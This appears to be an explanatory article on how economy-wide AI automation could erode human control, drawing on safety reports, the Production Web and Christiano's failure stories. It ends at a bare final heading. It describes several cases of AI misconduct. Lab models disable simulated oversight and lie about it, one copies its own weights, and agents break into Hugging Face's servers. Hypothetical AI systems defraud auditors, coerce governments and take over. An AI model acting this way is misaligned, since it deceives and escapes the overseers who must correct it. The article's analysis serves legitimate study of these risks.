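# Loss of human control through economy-wide automation by AI

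## What economy-wide automation and loss of control mean

Loss of human control through economy-wide automation is a possible outcome of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems run so much of an economy that people can no longer direct it or stop those systems. The concern is about general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of work, unlike a chess program or a spam filter. It is mainly about AI agents, which take actions over many steps (buying supplies, writing code, sending messages) with little human input. Researchers disagree about whether and how people would lose control. Some expect a gradual loss without any hostile AI, others expect AI systems to seize power suddenly, and some doubt both. They disagree partly because "automation" and "control" each cover several things that can happen separately.

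### Four layers of one company

A firm that makes battery cells has to coat metal foil, cut and stack electrodes, and charge the finished cells for the first time. It also has to run payroll, place purchase orders and email carmakers. Its managers decide who or what does each job, how fast the line runs and which lithium supplier gets the next contract. Its investment decisions tie up money for years, for example in a second plant or a switch to a different chemistry. Some people check all of this. Inspectors pull cells off the line and cut them open, auditors go through the books, the board questions the chief executive, and the fire authority can shut the building.

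Economy-wide automation means that AI and robots replace people in most of the work, management, investment and supervision, across most industries. Automation in the familiar sense replaces people only in the work. A robot that stacks battery electrodes does what people used to do by hand, but an engineer chose it, a shift manager sets its speed, and an inspector who is unhappy with the cells can stop it. Economists' traditional view that new machinery does not cause lasting unemployment is based on long experience with this arrangement. It is a much weaker guide to a company in which one AI system also sets the production plan, another decides which machines to buy (including which AI systems), and a third reports to the owners on whether the first two are doing well.

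A firm need not automate the layers in that order. It could keep every worker on the line and hand all the layers above them to software. The workers would still earn wages, but people would no longer run the company. Or the firm could automate the whole line and keep a human manager, investor and inspector, which would make it a very advanced version of an ordinary factory. Supervision means people checking what an AI system does, with the power to correct or stop it. It matters more than its share of the payroll suggests because it is the layer through which people could take back the others.

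Income is also divided between labour and capital. Suppose the battery maker sells cells for 100 million dollars a year and spends 60 million on materials, power and other bought-in goods. The remaining 40 million is its contribution to national income. If 26 million goes to employees, the labour share is 65%. The other 35%, which goes to the plant's owners and those who lent against it, is the capital share. If machines then take over most of the work and wages fall to 4 million, while sales and purchases stay the same, the labour share drops to 10%. The company still produces as much as before, and the former employees may be no poorer if they own the shares. National figures add up the same split across the whole economy.

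### What it is that people would lose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the definition of loss of control with the broadest backing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs this review of research, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on it. The report applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). An AI system doing something its user did not want is far from enough to meet this definition.

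They hold that such a scenario needs capable systems, a propensity in those systems to use their capabilities against human control, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. They say the opportunity depends on how critical the processes are that the system touches, what channels it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do, such as executing code, opening accounts or making payments. An agent that runs the battery maker's purchasing and bank accounts has much more opportunity than one that answers its customers. Economy-wide automation would supply the opportunity on a large scale, whether or not the systems had the capabilities and the propensity.

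In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues limit their discussion to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. They exclude "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so widely for decisions and other important functions that their control wears away. Much of the worry about an automated economy is about the passive kind, so a reassuring conclusion about the active kind does not resolve that worry.

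In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (July 2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues start from the human side instead. They complain that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, or more briefly to "set and get goals". As an example, they point out that a farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. Control in this sense depends on whether people can do what they want to do, and power over any particular machine is only one means to that.

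On this account, control has four requirements. Suppose the battery maker's owners want the plant to stop polluting a river. First, they must be able to set that goal and change it later. Second, they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which here means readings from the river, someone to act on them and a valve that closes. Third, they need what cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, calls requisite variety, which is roughly a range of responses wide enough to deal with whatever gets in the way. Fourth, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole, so that a purchasing department with orders to cut costs does not keep buying the solvent that causes the pollution. If any one of these fails, for example because no person can interpret the readings, the owners have lost some control, even if no AI has gained any.

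Chin and colleagues accept that their broad definition covers losses of control that have existed for a long time. They are surely right, but this means that the term alone no longer identifies a catastrophe. One has to add who has lost control and at what level, as they do, and also how bad the loss is and how long it lasts. I think the human-side definition would be better for noticing a problem early if the ordinary English word didn't invite confusion with the graver sense. The safety report's definition is the better guide to which losses people could not undo.

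AI takeover is a stronger claim than economy-wide automation or loss of control. It means that AI systems hold decisive power over resources and institutions, whether they got it by force, by fraud or by legal means such as buying companies. A takeover would involve a loss of human control, but people could also lose control without one. For example, a thousand automated firms might carry on in directions that nobody chose or can change, with no AI system or group of systems in charge.

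Alignment is how far a system does what people want, and it matters which people. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The battery maker's purchasing agent, for example, could do exactly what the shareholders want while working against the town downstream. Misalignment can arise because someone gave the system a poor stand-in for the real goal, or because the system learned the wrong goal from good training. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An economy is aligned to the extent that its companies, markets and public bodies end up serving people, and it can be misaligned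 even if every AI system in it follows instructions.

### Poorer, less influential, or unable to turn back

Automation may make people poorer, reduce their influence over what the economy does, or become impossible for them to reverse. Discussions of automation often conflate these three outcomes, which have different causes and remedies.

People can be poor and still have a good deal of influence. If a battery plant dismisses its workers, the town may suffer badly, but its voters can still press for a tax on the owners, and a government can still close the plant. People can also lose influence while their incomes rise. Pensioners might live well on dividends from a company whose plans no person sets or understands, and they would see no sign of this in their bank statements. Wage and unemployment figures, though useful, are therefore weak evidence of how much control people have.

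Both conditions might be temporary, but they would become permanent if something prevented people from reversing them. For example, the electricity grid might depend on the plant's batteries, and nobody alive might know how to make them without the AI systems, so switching the systems off would cause blackouts. Or the people who want a change might have no way left to force one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That definition doesn't require poverty or deaths, so it would arguably include the case of a comfortable population that could never again change the direction of its economy.

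### Where the idea comes from

Fear of machines beyond human control goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The economic version of this fear is more recent. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an "ascended economy" of companies that trade with one another without involving people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people could gradually lose influence as AI systems pursue what is easy to measure. In 2021 he wrote a story about automated firms whose human overseers cannot judge what the firms are doing. The same year, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described the Production Web, a network of automated companies that drifts out of human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from the economy to the state and culture, and its title became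 the usual name for the slow loss of human influence. General news coverage followed in the autumn of 2026. Associated Press published *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* in September, after several executives had endorsed slowing AI development, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment to a wide audience on 19 October.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

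How close any of this is depends partly on how much AI agents can do unaided. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and gauges each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

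METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

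Success half the time is also a modest standard for a business. A battery maker would not give its accounts to an agent that gets half its jobs wrong. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Models did poorly on the tasks in the November update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If that pattern carries over to the battery maker, agents are closer to taking over coding work, where a test soon shows whether the code runs, than to making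 good investment decisions, whose results may not be known for years.

### Could current systems cause a loss of control?

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They had seen some of the relevant behaviour, but mostly in laboratories and in crude form. Models told to reach a goal at all costs disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. One model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete steps that real self-replication would require, such as passing a cloud-computing provider's identity checks. They were also bad at keeping track of long tasks and handling surprises. Loss of control would require many such abilities together, over a long period, outside the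 laboratory.

The February edition still appears to be the latest, but its discussion of long tasks is out of date. Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months for task length and reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Reliable completion is a stricter standard than METR's 50% success rate, so the half hour is not directly comparable with METR's 27 hours, but the difference in standards cannot explain the whole gap.

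During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents got onto the internet and, over several days, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Painter (2026), METR's president, discussed the breach before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. People regained control, so the breach was not a loss of control in the safety report's sense. Still, Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the laboratories responded by locking systems down while the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind what the systems can do.

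The closest thing to a newer official assessment is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which deals more narrowly with AI that automates research and development. The reviewers agreed with the AI company Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review leaves open how much control people would keep over an economy run by such systems.

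## Why companies would remove people from decisions

When an AI agent is able to run a battery maker's purchasing, someone at the company still has to give it the job and decide whether anyone will keep checking its orders. The economic argument for loss of control is that competition would push most of the people making these decisions to give up the checks a few at a time, even if they are careful and like being in charge.

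### The Production Web

Andrew Critch made the argument through short stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many companies and AI systems hold power, rather than just one.

In the first story, a new algorithm combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software direct their staff and even settle quarrels. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so the tools spread through nearly every industry, and some companies automate the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and start to trade mainly with one another. Suppliers of materials, buildings and power join manufacturers whose robots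 can make almost anything, until the group (the production web) needs nothing from other companies. One member then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Few people have cause to complain at this point, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Each company's objective is loosely to maximise production in its sector, but it is actually an opaque mass of parameters that developers tuned for good business results in the early years. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because antitrust policy looks for harm to consumers, and prices are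 low. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies go on to use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The software writes code from plain-language instructions, and some companies use it to build automated negotiators. Later one company adds a program that decides what to build next and gives the orders, and the story ends the same way as the first version.

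Banks and governments cope better in the third version. Some banks automate themselves and keep up with the payments. Regulators demand regular reports on the companies' spending, how it relates to their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and these countries' output and export earnings boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose significance. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

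Critch also tells a fast version, in which most of the change takes about a year. It centres on decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make deals and hold digital money without human managers. Within 150 days they have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses, run anonymous news sites that flatter them, and send armed drones to pressure some heads of state into signing a disarmament deal. Then they cover the land with factories that build more factories. This version relies much more on scheming by the AI systems than the slow versions do, so it is weaker as an argument about ordinary competition.

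### An outcome that no single actor brings about

Critch explains the common ending with the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the person in front can change several times without changing where the group eats.

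In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce. Critch describes it as a control loop, in which departures from the course trigger corrections, as in a thermostat. A slower company loses orders to a faster one, then either copies its rival or shrinks. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and whether banks automate or companies bypass them.

If this is right, shutting down one company or fixing its AI system would achieve little, because rivals would take over its contracts. Critch says it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. The economic equivalent would be a rule for an entire industry. He wants measures that reduce competitive pressure as well as measures that give AI systems better goals, but says more work is needed on how much pressure would be tolerable in any given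 industry. There is a separate dispute about whether obedient AI systems would be enough on their own.

He also tells a story about two hostile countries in which having a human in the loop makes no difference. Each country builds a system to detect attacks. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, officials monitor the system and have public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. In both versions, a single false alarm kills everyone. A purchasing manager told to approve whatever the agent recommends would be a similarly weak safeguard.

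These illustrations assume that companies with people in charge fall behind, which is the claim most in need of evidence. Critch notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects are likely to differ between industries. Airlines, for example, don't win customers by cutting costs in ways that make crashes more likely. A company with few rivals can also keep slow managers for years. So it matters how much a company gains by removing people, and from which decisions.

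### What it costs to wait for a person

Suppose the battery maker's AI system plans a change of supplier in 100 steps that take one minute each, and people spend an hour reviewing each of ten steps. The plan takes 700 minutes, 600 of which are spent on review.

| | People review 10 steps | No human review |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes 1 minute per step | 700 minutes | 100 minutes |
| AI is ten times faster | 610 minutes | 10 minutes |

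Buying an AI system that works ten times as fast saves only 13% of the time, because the reviewers still need their ten hours. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Dropping review makes the process seven times as fast with the original system and 61 times as fast with the faster one. Each increase in the AI's speed therefore makes dropping review a bigger speedup, even if the reviewers are exactly as good at their jobs as before.

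The example assumes that work stops during each review. The company could instead have people check a sample of plans afterwards, which would add to its wage bill without delaying the work. However, they would find mistakes only after the orders had gone out, when it was too late to stop a bad order. The company could also have ten people review the ten steps at the same time, if the later steps did not depend on the earlier ones.

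The pressure to remove people from decisions should be strongest where a faster decision wins the deal, as in trading, online advertising and negotiations with other automated companies. It should be weaker where other steps take much longer than the decision. A battery maker gains little from choosing its lithium supplier ten hours sooner if the lithium then spends three weeks on a ship. The pressure should also grow as more of a company's suppliers and customers automate, because the company will spend less time waiting for people there to respond.

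### When a check pays for society but not for the company

Even a company in no hurry may drop a human check that costs more than it saves. Suppose a review costs $60 and catches half of all errors, and an uncaught error costs the company $10,000. The review saves, on average, half the error rate times $10,000. At an error rate of 2%, it saves $100, so the company keeps it. If a better AI system lowers the error rate to 0.5%, the review saves only $25, so the company drops it. The review breaks even at an error rate of 1.2%.

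Now suppose that each error costs $100,000 in total. The company still bears only $10,000 of this, and the rest falls on others, such as people who live downstream of the plant. At an error rate of 0.5%, the review is then worth $250 to society, more than four times what it costs. It would be better for society if the company kept paying for reviews until the error rate fell to 0.12%.

Over a million such decisions, the company would save $60 million by dropping review and lose $25 million to the 2,500 additional errors. It would come out $35 million ahead, while outsiders would lose $225 million. This can happen without anyone in the company being greedy or stupid, and even though the AI system has improved. The outsiders' loss is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and the usual remedies apply. For example, if the law made the company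 pay at least $24,000 of each $100,000 loss, review would again be worth paying for at the 0.5% error rate.

Some of what people lose when they drop checks is hard to measure. Richard Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, argues that gains in efficiency are easier to measure than losses of autonomy, by which he roughly means the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile. One of his examples is free trade. It benefited the United States economically, but American companies moved so much manufacturing abroad that even most military supply chains came to depend on Chinese production. He acknowledges the argument that mutual dependence makes war less likely, but responds that this dependence is lopsided. He also argues more broadly that economists tend to study small changes from the present, whereas political power depends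 on what would happen in the worst case.

The battery maker's accounts would show the hours saved by each dropped check, but not that after five years nobody on the staff could run purchasing if the agent failed or its vendor tripled the price. The company could insure against this by keeping people in practice, but it would pay for that every year and benefit only in a crisis. Ngo mostly leaves his readers to work out what the argument implies for advanced AI. He also concedes that thinkers who rely on economics did well at predicting how AI would spread and how much investment it would attract.

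### How much people already delegate

The most detailed figures cover software development, where AI agents first came into wide use, and come from Anthropic, a company that sells them. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening, which is plausible, although people can interrupt only the actions they notice.

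The same study covered agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But human involvement was lower on the most complex work (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic suggests several explanations, including that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is the problem in the supplier example.

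People have so far kept more control over what to do than over how to do it. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average. At the battery maker, this would be like handing over the work while keeping most of the management. The study left out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity, so the true amount of delegation is probably higher.

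In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in a mode where a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. The company's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists this as the default for interactive sessions in recent versions. Vonk (2026) explains in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that the change was made because users were approving 97% of the agent's requests for permission, often too fast to have read them. But they rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so they did exercise judgement when the question seemed worth their time.

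Before Claude Code's planned switch to automatic mode by default, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission requests switched off, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. The article also described an experiment behind the switch, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model stopped 89% of the same commands.

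Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unattended sessions, and paid testers in a practice environment may take less care than people working on their own files, but neither seems enough to explain a gap that large. The gap also suggests that it is too simple to say companies trade safety for speed. A company could replace its human reviewers with a model that is cheaper, faster and better at catching errors, and every figure it tracks would improve. But it would also have automated part of its supervision, and its remaining staff would depend on one AI system for information about another.

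Outside software, companies are much more cautious. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that every wholesale firm surveyed limited AI agents to looking things up, as did 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms. Even among companies that already use autonomous agents, willingness to remove people may have fallen. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked such companies whether they let agents make some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, 56% said yes, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). The drop suggests that companies can take back decisions they have delegated, but it could easily reflect a different mix of respondents, and the figure combines current practice with plans.

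### Reasons to keep people involved

Liability is the most direct reason for companies to move slowly, because it makes them pay for harm to others. But this works only if the law settles who is responsible and the company cannot pass the cost to someone else. Both conditions are in doubt for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for AI agents and whether they do so unfairly. If customers bore the losses, banks would have less reason to pay for checks on the agents. Liability also cannot fully cover very large harms, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

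Regulation can require a person to decide. Unlike a company's own good intentions, such a rule also binds the company's rivals, so no one loses business by obeying it. Critch's third story describes how this protection could fail if countries compete to attract automated companies. That seems too pessimistic about large markets, because a government can apply its rules to anything sold within its borders, wherever the seller is based, and an exporter may prefer to follow the strictest rules among its main markets. Small countries that depend on foreign investment would find it harder to keep such rules.

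Customers also influence whether companies keep people in decisions. Carmakers that buy battery cells may insist on a named engineer who is responsible for any faulty batch. In finance, Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the software company Taktile, says firms still need rules, testing and human review for the cases where judgement matters (Mills, 2026, *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*). But customers' trust depends on experience, so the carmakers might well stop asking for the engineer if automated suppliers delivered fewer faulty batches.

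*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the use of AI in safety-critical work, where mistakes can kill, lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety. One example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which performed much worse in hospitals than its developer had reported. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted. A hospital that has had such an experience will want evidence from its own wards before it removes people from decisions.

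The two researchers and a colleague have since restated the case for a time of much stronger AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they hold that the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. They criticise the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and note that both the AI industry's chief executives and some of its fiercest critics hold it.

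Mills's examples fit this account. Microsoft's rollout of its own AI assistant to its salespeople slowed until engineers studied how the salespeople worked and redesigned the tool to suit them. Rodrigo Madanes of the consultancy EY said that privacy and compliance requirements can make a pilot that looked easy much harder to expand. Speeding up one part of a process can also just move the bottleneck to another part.

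People may also stay involved in decisions because they are useful. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found that users who knew little about the task achieved verified success 15% of the time, versus 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the gap lasts, companies will have good commercial reasons to keep people involved in investment and strategy long after automating purchasing.

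All this is a stronger argument about how quickly automation will happen than about where it will end up. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat today's obstacles as permanent, and they want to remove some of them, for example by finding ways to speed up drug testing. A slow transition would give governments valuable time to notice problems and adapt. But a company's own habits do not slow down a new competitor that never had them. A battery start-up that used AI agents for purchasing from its first day would have no workflows to redesign. Laws, trials and physical delays would still hold it back like any other company, so those obstacles should last longer than organisational inertia.

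### Evidence that would favour each side

Current use of AI agents fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. Agents have spread fastest in software, where mistakes are usually easy to undo and tests can catch many of them. Critch would expect competition to have its first effects there, and Kapoor and colleagues would expect the fewest obstacles there.

Evidence from other industries over the next few years should be more informative. It would support Critch if wholesalers and retailers began to let agents place orders without approval and said they did so because rivals had. The support would be stronger if companies that removed people then took market share from those that did not, and if governments relaxed their rules after automated companies moved abroad. The view that delegation will be slow would gain support if cautious companies kept their market share for years while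 agents became much more capable. Anthropic calls the gap between what agents can do and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". If the overhang kept growing, that would suggest that organisations control how fast they delegate. They probably do not if it closed soon after each new model came out.

The error rate at which companies drop human review would be more informative than the number of companies that drop it. A company that stops checking once errors are rare enough to be harmless to everyone has made a sensible decision. The worrying cases lie between the two break-even points in the $60 example, where the company gains and outsiders lose. Identifying them would require data on errors and on who bears the cost, which companies seldom publish. It would also help to know whether companies bring people back after an expensive failure and keep them. If they do, competition is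 weaker than Critch supposes, but if they remove people again after one quarter, his restaurant walkers are a good description.

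## Why supervision fails when people cannot judge the work

The $60 review of the battery maker's orders was worth paying for only because the reviewer caught half of all errors. If the reviewer could no longer tell a good order from a bad one, the company might keep paying for reviews that caught no errors. A person would still sign off every order, but would be in charge only formally. Paul Christiano has described how this could happen to a whole economy, and experiments on people who check automated work suggest how it might start.

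### A story in which every report is good

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, design new robots, and invest money using forecasts and audits that other AI systems produce. Investors can't tell whether the boom is a bubble, but people still broadly understand what the factories are doing.

Soon people no longer understand the work. Nobody can explain why one robot design is better than another, or assess an investment that depends on the state of a strange new economy in six months. So people judge by results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and cities stay safe in war games. At this point, the battery maker's engineers would stop asking why the line runs as it does and look only at how many cells pass inspection.

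At first the failures are obvious. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results with no revenue behind them. People fix these problems fairly easily by training the systems on what investigators eventually find, so that a fraud discovered a year later counts heavily against the system that committed it. They also install more sensors and audit the auditors.

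Each fix works, but it penalises only the frauds that somebody discovers. This does little harm while people understand the factories, because they can discover nearly everything that matters. It becomes serious later in the story, when factories mostly make parts for other factories, chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants, and machines build the sensors. To find out whether a factory is making consumer goods or weapons, people have to ask an AI system. After an alarm, some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more suspicious, always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way a person would understand, and people become numb to the warnings.

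For a long time people can still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would fall behind militarily, and most people are healthier and happier than before. Eventually the whole system for detecting problems fails, and the reports remain perfect even though people are dead or powerless. No smaller disaster warns people beforehand, because the AI systems have become very good at preventing anything that would show up on camera.

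Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. It assumes that alignment is harder, society copes better and the outcome is worse than he expected, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile. He suspected that a real society would be less competent and that theft by AI systems would be widespread much earlier. He also thought a slower transition would be much less frightening, since people would have time to solve the problems. The story leaves out the alignment research that AI assistants would be doing in the meantime, which is a large omission.

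The story's most debatable assumption is that the AI systems learn to make things look good under any later inspection. They might instead learn what people actually wanted and stay honest even where nobody could check. But people in the story would see the same good reports in either case, so they would be relying on luck.

### Pursuing what can be measured

Part I of Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why the measured result and the real goal might diverge. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is harder to improve this way, because no quick score shows whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources.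 Christiano expects AI to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever scores best.

Institutions already rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. Profit is a proxy for service to customers, and falling complaints are a proxy for good policing. Christiano argues that if these proxies were optimised much more strongly, companies would come to profit mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while police forces would create a false sense of security. When investors tried to do some good with their profits, their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

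People would notice some of this and improve the proxies. In time, though, choosing better proxies would become too hard for them, and they would hand that job to AI systems too, and judge the results by yet another proxy. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, as people really would be getting richer for a while. (Part II of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence, which is a theory of takeover.)

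An economist could fairly object that proxies have always been imperfect, yet companies pursuing profit have made most people much better off. To answer this, Christiano needs to explain why searching harder for a good score would cause harm rather than just bring smaller gains than the score indicates.

### Picking the best of a million designs

Suppose the battery maker's AI system proposes cell designs, and the company builds the one that scores highest on a test. The designs' true values follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each design's score is its true value plus an independent error with the same spread, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

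The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The average rises to 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 4.86 for a million. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the expected winning scores are about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's score is value and half is error.

| Designs tested | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if 1 design in 10,000 defeats the test |
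|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | −3.2 |

The economist is right when the test's errors are ordinary. The test then overstates the winner's value by 1.1 points when there are ten designs and by 3.4 points when there are a million. But the winner's true value also rises with the number of designs, so the company gets a better cell by testing more of them. A manager who understood the statistics could correct the overstatement by halving every score.

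The last column includes a rare, extreme kind of error. One design in 10,000 defeats the test, which raises the error in that design's score by 20 points and lowers its true value by 5. A company that tests ten designs will almost certainly not have one of these among them. With 1,000 designs, there is a 10% chance of at least one. With a million, there are about 100, and the best-scoring of them wins with about 18.5 points, although it is worse than an average design. Halving the score no longer corrects for the error. Even if defeating the test did not lower a design's true value, the winner would be worth only about 1.8, less than the winner among 1,000 ordinary designs.

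A capable AI system would also not draw designs at random. If it searches for high scores and defeating the test produces them, it will find designs that defeat the test far more often than one time in 10,000. The remedy is a second test that fails on different designs, like the extra sensors in Christiano's story. How well this works depends on who can judge the second test and whether the two tests share the same weaknesses.

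### What people miss

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Coding agents produce longer and more convincing work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have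 exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

The same researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that once the system had shown it was doing a good job, "then I become mindless." Another had started checking properly again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Visible failures seem to keep people alert, but the repairs in Christiano's society remove those failures.

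*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent and watch it work, in addition to reading the finished code. But because agent-written code is hard to review, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Better interfaces may not solve this. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

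These were mostly small studies of short tasks, and the participants had little to lose. A person could in principle have judged the work, so more time or stronger incentives might have helped. In the later stages of Christiano's story, even a diligent expert would fail. The experiments don't test that situation, but they give no reason to think people would do better in it.

### Whether checkers keep their skills

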